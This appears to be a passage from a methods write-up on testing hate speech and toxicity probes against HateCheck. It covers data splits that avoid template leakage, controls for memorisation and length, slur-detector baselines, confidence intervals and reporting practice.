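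Each contrast mainly repaired the error it targeted. A separate comparison, in familiar applications, added only the conversations without attacks. False alarms on such conversations fell from 57% to 22%, but false alarms on the formatted notices fell only from 96% to 89%. Similarly, a hate speech probe retrained on negation might improve on negated hateful statements but still flag reclaimed slurs.

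### How templates leak

HateCheck's counter-speech includes the sentence "Statements like '[IDENTITY] are scum' are deeply hurtful." A retrained probe can correctly classify it as non-hateful by giving "Statements like" a large negative score. The probe would then also classify the hateful sentence "Statements like '[IDENTITY] are scum' are perfectly true" as non-hateful.

A random split of the sentences would not reveal this, because most templates have seven versions. If half of all sentences go into the training set at random, the chance that at least one of a test sentence's six siblings is among them is about

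1 − (1/2)⁶ ≈ 98%

Holding out whole templates prevents this overlap, but different templates can share an opening. Whole classes have to be held out too.

Removing a class from the training set also requires removing its hateful partners, which may belong to other classes. If "[IDENTITY] are scum" stays in the training set as hateful while a quotation of it is in the test set, the probe learns to flag words that it must later accept. Luz de Araujo and Roth describe a similar problem with paraphrases. Swapping the names preserves the meaning of "Is Natalie dating Sophia?" but not of "Is Matthew lying to Nicole?" A model trained on only one of these patterns may give the same label to both.

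The following split avoids these problems:

1. Group each sentence with the others from its template and with every sentence connected to it through HateCheck's links. Never divide a group between training and testing.
2. Choose a test class, such as counter-speech, and hold out every group that contains one of its sentences. The hateful partners are then held out as well.
3. Train on the remaining groups and the original corpus. Choose the layer, pooling rule, penalty and threshold using only templates from the training classes.
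4. Repeat this for each class that contains harmless sentences.

Linked spelling variants should stay together because errors on them are related. For one of the models Wang and Song tested, errors on linked sentences with the same label had a correlation of 0.55.

Training data can also include the same opening with both labels, such as a denouncement and an endorsement that both begin with "Statements like". *Is Evaluation Awareness Just Format Sensitivity?* (2026) did this with probes that detect whether a prompt comes from a test. The probes could reach almost 100% accuracy from the prompt's format alone, so the researchers trained new ones on data in which both formats occurred with both labels.

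### Controls for memorisation and length

A linear probe can fit any labels for n activations if each activation has at least n − 1 numbers, except when the activations are arranged in special ways. Models with 7 or 8 billion parameters often have 4,096 numbers per activation, so a probe could in principle memorise the labels of all 3,728 HateCheck sentences, and perfect training accuracy would not show that retraining had repaired it.

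Shuffled labels help measure this. For each contrast pair, a researcher tosses a coin to decide whether to swap the two labels, then does the same for every version of the pair. A probe trained on these labels can still do well on a random split by memorising templates. On held-out templates its average accuracy should be close to 50%, and a clearly higher average suggests a leak. Repeating the shuffle many times also shows how much the score varies by chance, which matters because only 96 of the harmless templates cover all seven groups.

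As with the probes of Waldis and colleagues, shuffling can't rule out that the probe relies on a lexical shortcut, such as the phrase "Statements like", so a lexical baseline trained on the same pairs is also needed. In Schwarz's study, such a baseline did almost as well as the activations.

Length needs a separate check because a denouncement is always longer than the statement it quotes, so a length rule could separate F3 from F20 quite well. *Probing and Steering Evaluation Awareness of Language Models* (2025) compared its probes with simple rules based on prompt length or special tokens, and with random directions. Adding neutral words to the hateful partners would remove the length cue.

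### What a repaired probe would show

Suppose that the original probe can't separate the sentences in most contrast pairs, even by ranking them. The retrained probe's balanced pair accuracy could then have these explanations:

| New templates, trained classes | Held-out class | Most likely explanation |
|---|---|---|
| About 50% | About 50% | The probe can't read the distinction from these activations |
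| High | About 50% | The probe learned wording, or a distinction specific to the trained classes |
| High | High | The activations contain a more general distinction that the original probe didn't use |

Low accuracy doesn't prove that the information is absent. It may be in another layer or in a form that a linear probe can't detect, or there may be too few templates to find it. Before concluding that it is absent, the researcher should try other layers, other pooling rules, and activations from texts preceded by a definition of use and mention.

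High accuracy on a held-out class would be good evidence that the distinction is readable, provided that the lexical and length baselines fail. But the language model may not use the distinction, a point Kale and Vishwanath make about probes in general, citing earlier work. To test this, a researcher could remove the retrained probe's direction from the activations and ask the model whether each text is hateful. If its answers on contrast pairs get worse, and removing random directions has no such effect, the model probably relies on information along that direction. If its answers stay the same, the model may not use the direction, or it may have the same information elsewhere.

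## Which test categories best expose a slur detector

Negated hate was one of the hardest HateCheck tests for the detectors of 2021, but a detector that only looked for slurs would pass it, because sentences like "No [IDENTITY] deserves to die" contain no slur. So a difficult test may not show whether a probe relies on slurs. To find the tests that do, we can calculate how simple word rules would score on each one.

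### Three artificial detectors

The calculation uses three invented detectors that ignore meaning entirely:

- The slur detector flags a sentence if it contains a slur as a separate word with its usual spelling.
- The hostile-word detector flags a sentence if it contains a slur, a swear word or another hostile word, such as "hate", "scum" or "die".
- The word-and-group detector flags a sentence only if it contains both a hostile word and the name of a protected group. A slur counts as both.

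The table gives the percentage of sentences each would classify correctly. "Low" means only some of the sentences happen to trigger the rule, such as "I'd rather die than date [IDENTITY]" in F4. The predictions assume that the word lists cover every slur and hostile word in the suite, and that every homonym in F8 is spelled like a listed slur.

| Test | Correct label | Sentences | Slur detector | Hostile-word detector | Word-and-group detector |
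|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| F4 Implicit derogation | hateful | 140 | 0 | low | low |
| F7 Hate with a slur | hateful | 144 | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| F8 Harmless homonyms of slurs | non-hateful | 30 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| F9 Reclaimed slurs | non-hateful | 81 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| F10 Hate with swearing | hateful | 140 | 0 | 100 | 100 |
| F11 Harmless swearing | non-hateful | 100 | 100 | 0 | 100 |
| F14 Hate by negating something positive | hateful | 140 | 0 | low | low |
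| F15 Negated hate | non-hateful | 133 | 100 | 0 | 0 |
| F18 Neutral statements about a group | non-hateful | 126 | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| F20 Counter-speech that quotes hate | non-hateful | 173 | 69 | 0 | 0 |
| F21 Counter-speech that refers to hate | non-hateful | 141 | 74 | 0 | 0 |
| F25–F29 Altered spelling | hateful | 760 | 0 | low | low |

Failing F15 is evidence of a broader shortcut than slur detection. The slur detector gets every F15 sentence right, while the hostile-word and word-and-group detectors get every one wrong. When F15 is paired with hateful threats (F6), all three detectors have a balanced pair accuracy of 50%, so a report on a probe should also give its accuracy on each category.

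All three detectors get the same scores on F7, F8 and F9, so these tests can show that a detector reacts to slurs but not that it reacts only to slurs. Tests of hateful swearing help make that distinction, because only the slur detector misses it.

None of the three detectors fails F18, which contains neutral statements such as "I live with two [IDENTITY]". A detector that fails it probably reacts to the group's name. Röttger and colleagues found that the BERT classifier trained on Davidson's tweets flagged 79% of these neutral statements and 78% of positive ones such as "I love [IDENTITY]". It flagged 87% of the negated-hate sentences, so group names alone could account for most of those errors. Perspective flagged 16% of the neutral statements and 96% of the negated hate, which suggests that it reacts to hostile words instead. It also flagged 46% of the positive statements, so group names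 may still have some effect.

### Slurs inside counter-speech

A denouncement that contains a slur can separate reacting to the slur from recognising hate, because the text itself makes the speaker's objection clear. Röttger and colleagues don't report how many of HateCheck's 314 counter-speech sentences contain one, but the size of each test is enough to work it out. A group template gives seven sentences and a slur template gives 18, one for each slur on the hateful list. A test with g group templates and s slur templates therefore has 7g + 18s sentences, and only one combination of whole numbers fits each counter-speech test:

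F20: 173 = 7 × 17 + 18 × 3

F21: 141 = 7 × 15 + 18 × 2

This gives 54 sentences with a slur in F20 and 36 in F21, or 90 of the 314. Applying the same formula to all the tests that use templates gives 421 templates covering all seven groups, which matches the number Wang and Song found in the data. Researchers can find the 90 sentences by searching the published templates for the slur slot.

These sentences are a better contrast to F7 than reclaimed slurs (F9) are. They use the same 18 slurs as F7 in the same proportions, so a partial word list can't score misleadingly well on the comparison, as it can with F9.

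The other 224 counter-speech sentences contain no slur, so the slur detector passes them. It therefore scores about 70% on counter-speech overall, even though it fails every sentence with a slur, and those are the only ones that could expose it. A single score for F20 or F21 combines sentences with and without slurs, which test different things.

SiftNinja's results show how useful the split could be. It wrongly flagged 29 of the 141 sentences in F21 but none of the 140 hateful sentences in F2, which call groups "disgusting" or "vile". Such words are therefore unlikely to explain its errors on F21, and F21's 36 sentences with slurs are the more likely cause.

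SiftNinja's overall results also resemble those of the slur detector. The slur detector would catch only F7's 144 sentences, or 5.6% of the hateful sentences in HateCheck, and would pass 82.7% of the harmless ones. SiftNinja caught 9.0% and passed 86.6%. Of its 156 false alarms, 150 were in the four harmless tests that contain slurs or their homonyms. Unlike the slur detector, though, SiftNinja caught only half of the sentences in F7.

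The slur detector's overall accuracy would be 29.7%, slightly worse than the 31.2% of a detector that never flags anything. It would still pass every case in three of the harmless tests in the table.

Separating sentences with slurs from those without matters for newer models as well. MiniMax's explanations for its 27 errors on F20 often mentioned the quotation but cited the derogatory phrase inside it as the problem. Wang and Song found that these errors were spread evenly across groups, but they don't report how many of the sentences contained a slur. If slurs made no difference, about 8 would be expected. If the count was 20 or more, MiniMax would be reacting to slurs in particular.

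### Hate without the slur

A slur detector also misses hate that contains no slurs, such as "[IDENTITY] belong in a zoo" from HateCheck's implicit derogation category (F4). SiftNinja caught none of the 140 sentences in this category, while the other three detectors caught between 61% and 85%. But a low score on F4 doesn't show that a detector relies on slurs, because a hostile-word detector would miss most of these sentences too.

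Explicit hate without slurs is more specific. "[IDENTITY] are scum", from the test for dehumanisation (F3), gets past the slur detector but neither of the other two. Comparing F3 with the reclaimed slurs in F9 gives an especially clear contrast, because the hateful sentences contain no slurs and the harmless ones all do. The figures are in per cent:

| Detector | F3 correct | F9 correct | Average |
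|---|---|---|---|
| Slur detector (predicted) | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Hostile-word detector (predicted) | 100 | 0 | 50 |
| BERT (Davidson) | 91.4 | 39.5 | 65 |
| BERT (Founta) | 80.7 | 33.3 | 57 |
| Perspective | 98.6 | 28.4 | 64 |
| SiftNinja | 10.0 | 18.5 | 14 |

An average below 50% means that the detector flags harmless sentences with slurs more often than hateful sentences without them. Only SiftNinja does this. The other three detectors flag most reclaimed slurs but also catch explicit hate without slurs, so they behave much less like slur detectors. For testing a probe, the 90 denouncements with slurs would be better than F9 in this comparison because their labels are clearer.

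The altered-spelling tests (F25–F29) are less useful because, by the same calculation as before, only 144 of their 760 sentences contain a slur. In the rest, the spelling changes affect another word, which sometimes isn't hostile. One template in F28 puts spaces between the letters of the group's name and leaves the swear word intact, so the hostile-word detector would still catch the sentence.

Results on altered slurs are hard to interpret. A sentence like "Typical [SLUR] behaviour" is hateful only because of the slur, so a detector that can't read the altered word has no other evidence of hate. A probe may miss the slur simply because the added spaces make the language model split it into single letters. Catching the slur also proves little, because a slur list that first undid the spelling changes would catch it too. Such a list would score 26% to 31% on F27, F28 and F29, where SiftNinja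 scored 14% to 23%.

A cleaner experiment would add and remove the slur without changing whether the sentence is hateful. F7 is a poor source for this, because "You are just a [SLUR] to me" usually stops being hateful when a neutral group name replaces the slur. Researchers would have to write sets of four sentences, such as these invented ones:

| | With a slur | Without a slur |
|---|---|---|
| Hateful | "F\*gs should lose the right to vote." | "Gay people should lose the right to vote." |
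| Harmless | "He called us f\*gs, so I reported him." | "He insulted us, so I reported him." |

Suppose a probe scores the hateful sentences +6 with the slur and +1 without it, and the harmless ones +3 and −3. The slur raises the score by 5 in the hateful sentences and 6 in the harmless ones, an average of 5.5. Hostility raises it by 3 with the slur and 4 without it, an average of 3.5. The probe responds to hostility, but it responds more strongly to the slur, so the harmless sentence with the slur scores higher than the hateful one without it. With a threshold of zero, the probe would misclassify only the harmless sentence with the slur, and the verdicts alone wouldn't show how the two effects compare.

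### Tests that are unfair to a toxicity probe

"You make me sick" is toxic but isn't hate speech, so a toxicity probe that flags it is working as trained. The same is true for most of the 127 sentences in F23 and F24. A toxicity detector that flagged all 127 and made no other mistakes would score only 89% on HateCheck's non-hateful sentences.

Harmless swearing (F11) is less clear-cut. "F\*cking hell, what a day" attacks nobody, but some annotators label any swearing as toxic. If the training data follow that convention, HateCheck's labels for F11 don't suit the probe either. Counting F23 and F24, the mismatch would then affect 227 of the 1,165 harmless sentences, about a fifth. Researchers can check how the training corpus labels comments that contain swearing but no insult.

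Annotators may also label reclaimed slurs as toxic, especially if they don't know who wrote the post. They may label implicit derogation, such as a politely worded insinuation, as harmless, in which case a probe that misses it has learned the labels correctly.

Under both definitions, homonyms, negated hate, neutral statements about groups and civil counter-speech should count as harmless, and explicit hate should count as harmful. A comparison limited to these tests would be fair to a toxicity probe. For the whole suite, a researcher could use Kim's relabelled version and count both "hateful" and "offensive" sentences as toxic.

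Errors on the tests that remain after removing the unfair ones still count against a toxicity probe. For example, the difference between toxicity and hate speech can't explain why a probe would flag "No [IDENTITY] deserves to die".

### What 30 and 81 sentences can show

The tests that contain harmless slurs are among HateCheck's smallest. For a detector that classifies a share p of n sentences correctly, the Wilson method gives an approximate 95% confidence interval that works reasonably well for small samples:

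[p + z²/(2n) ± z·√(p(1 − p)/n + z²/(4n²))] / (1 + z²/n), where z = 1.96

For the four detectors of 2021, this gives:

| Detector | Homonyms correct, of 30 | 95% interval (%) | Reclaimed slurs correct, of 81 | 95% interval (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BERT (Davidson) | 20 | 49–81 | 32 | 30–50 |
| BERT (Founta) | 21 | 52–83 | 27 | 24–44 |
| Perspective | 19 | 46–78 | 23 | 20–39 |
| SiftNinja | 10 | 19–51 | 15 | 12–28 |

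The intervals are narrower for the reclaimed slurs than for the homonyms, but they are still 16 to 21 points wide. Narrowing an interval to five points on either side of a 50% score would take about 385 independent sentences.

When two detectors classify the same sentences, comparing their results sentence by sentence is more precise than checking whether their intervals overlap. Suppose a probe gets six homonyms right that a lexical baseline gets wrong, and the baseline gets none right that the probe gets wrong. An exact test then gives p ≈ 0.03, even though the two intervals may overlap widely.

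These intervals are also valid only if errors on different sentences are independent. Röttger and colleagues wrote the homonym and reclaimed-slur sentences individually, so neither test contains copies of a template. But the 81 reclaimed uses involve only five different slurs, and SiftNinja classified every sentence correctly for one slur and every sentence incorrectly for the other four. If we treat the slurs as the sample, one success out of five gives an interval of 4% to 62%. The narrower interval of 12% to 28% applies only to how SiftNinja would do on more sentences with the same five slurs.

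The breakdown by slur is worth reporting even for a good detector. GLM, one of Wang and Song's models, had a balanced accuracy of 96.5% on the whole suite, but it wrongly flagged 8 of HateCheck's 19 reclaimed-slur sentences about Black people, an error rate of 42% (interval 23% to 64%).

Template copies cause a similar loss of precision in the larger tests. If errors on any two copies of the same template have a correlation of ρ, n sentences in groups of m provide about as much information as

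n / (1 + (m − 1)ρ)

independent ones. With ρ = 0.5, the 133 negated-hate sentences are worth about 33, since each template has seven copies. The 90 denouncements with slurs are worth fewer than 10, because they come from only five templates with 18 copies each. The value of 0.5 is only an example, and the true correlation depends on the detector. A probe that reacts to some slurs but not others would have a lower one, although its errors on the same slur would then be correlated across templates.

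### Ranking the harmless tests

How well a harmless test exposes a slur detector depends on whether it isolates the slur, whether the label can be determined from the text, whether that label is also valid for a toxicity probe, and whether there are enough cases. Isolation matters most because a test without it measures something else. The number of cases matters least because researchers can write more.

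| Rank | Test | Isolates the slur | Text settles the label | Valid for toxicity | Enough cases |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Counter-speech with a slur | yes | yes | yes, if civil | 90, but only 5 templates |
| 2 | Slur homonyms (F8) | only its spelling | yes | yes | no, only 30 |
| 3 | Reclaimed slurs (F9) | yes | not always | disputed | 81, but only 5 slurs |
| 4 | Negated hate (F15) | no | yes | yes | 133 from 19 templates |
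| 5 | Counter-speech without a slur | no | yes | yes, if civil | 224 from 32 templates |
| 6 | Harmless swearing (F11) | no | yes | disputed | 100 |
| 7 | Abuse of other targets (F23, F24) | no | yes | no | 127 |

Counter-speech that contains a slur best exposes a slur detector because the speaker uses or refers to the slur in its offensive sense while clearly objecting to it. A detector that flags these sentences but not otherwise similar ones without a slur is probably reacting to the slur. The main weakness of this category is that it has too few templates, and adding ten or twenty would improve the test considerably.

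Homonyms expose a word list better than they expose a probe that detects slurs. A language model's activations may well encode that "f\*g" means a cigarette in one sentence and is a slur in another. A probe that reads this difference would pass F8 but could still flag every real slur, however the speaker uses it. Passing F8 therefore rules out only the simplest shortcut, reacting to spelling alone. Failing F8 is clearer evidence of a shortcut, at least when the words that settle the meaning come early enough for the model to use them.

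Reclaimed slurs (F9) isolate the slur better than homonyms do, but they rank lower because an error on them may reflect missing information about the speaker or a different view of reclamation rather than a shortcut.

Negated hate and ordinary counter-speech are still important for testing a probe in general, but they can't show that slurs, rather than hostile words or group names, cause the errors.

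### How to report the results

A probe's classifications should always be reported with its raw scores. Suppose two probes both flag every denouncement that contains a slur, and both give the hateful slurs in F7 an average score of +5. If the first probe gives the denouncements an average of +0.2 and the second gives them +4.8, their accuracies are identical. But a slightly higher threshold would correct many of the first probe's errors, while the second probe barely distinguishes the denouncements from hateful uses of slurs.

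Raw scores have no natural unit, so researchers need a common scale to compare probes. One option is to divide each difference by the gap between the probe's average scores on explicit hate (F3) and on neutral statements about groups (F18). If that gap is 10 for both probes, the scaled average difference between hateful slurs and denouncements is 0.48 for the first probe and 0.02 for the second.

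A prompted language model's confidence is not a reliable substitute for such a margin. Wang and Song prompted their models for a confidence score between 0 and 1, and MiniMax's score was at least 0.9 for 84% of its errors.

A useful report on a probe would include the following:

1. Paired scores. Compare F7 with the denouncements that contain slurs, then with F8 and F9, using only slurs that occur in both sets. Give the accuracy on each side, the balanced pair accuracy and the results for each slur.
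2. Raw score margins. Give the average difference between the hateful and harmless sentences, and the share of pairs in which the hateful sentence scores higher.
3. The reversed comparison. Report how often explicit hate without a slur scores higher than a harmless sentence with one. A result below 50% is a strong sign that slurs outweigh hostility.
4. A lexical baseline with the same training texts and threshold rule as the probe. Include a plain slur list as well, because a trained baseline may also learn words that are typical of denouncements.
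5. Controls for other shortcuts. Give separate results for negated hate, harmless swearing and neutral statements about groups. For a toxicity probe, leave F23, F24 and insulting counter-speech out of the harmless total.
6. Intervals that respect the copies. Resample whole templates, and check separately how much the result depends on any one slur. With only five templates, report each template's result, since resampling so few gives unreliable intervals.
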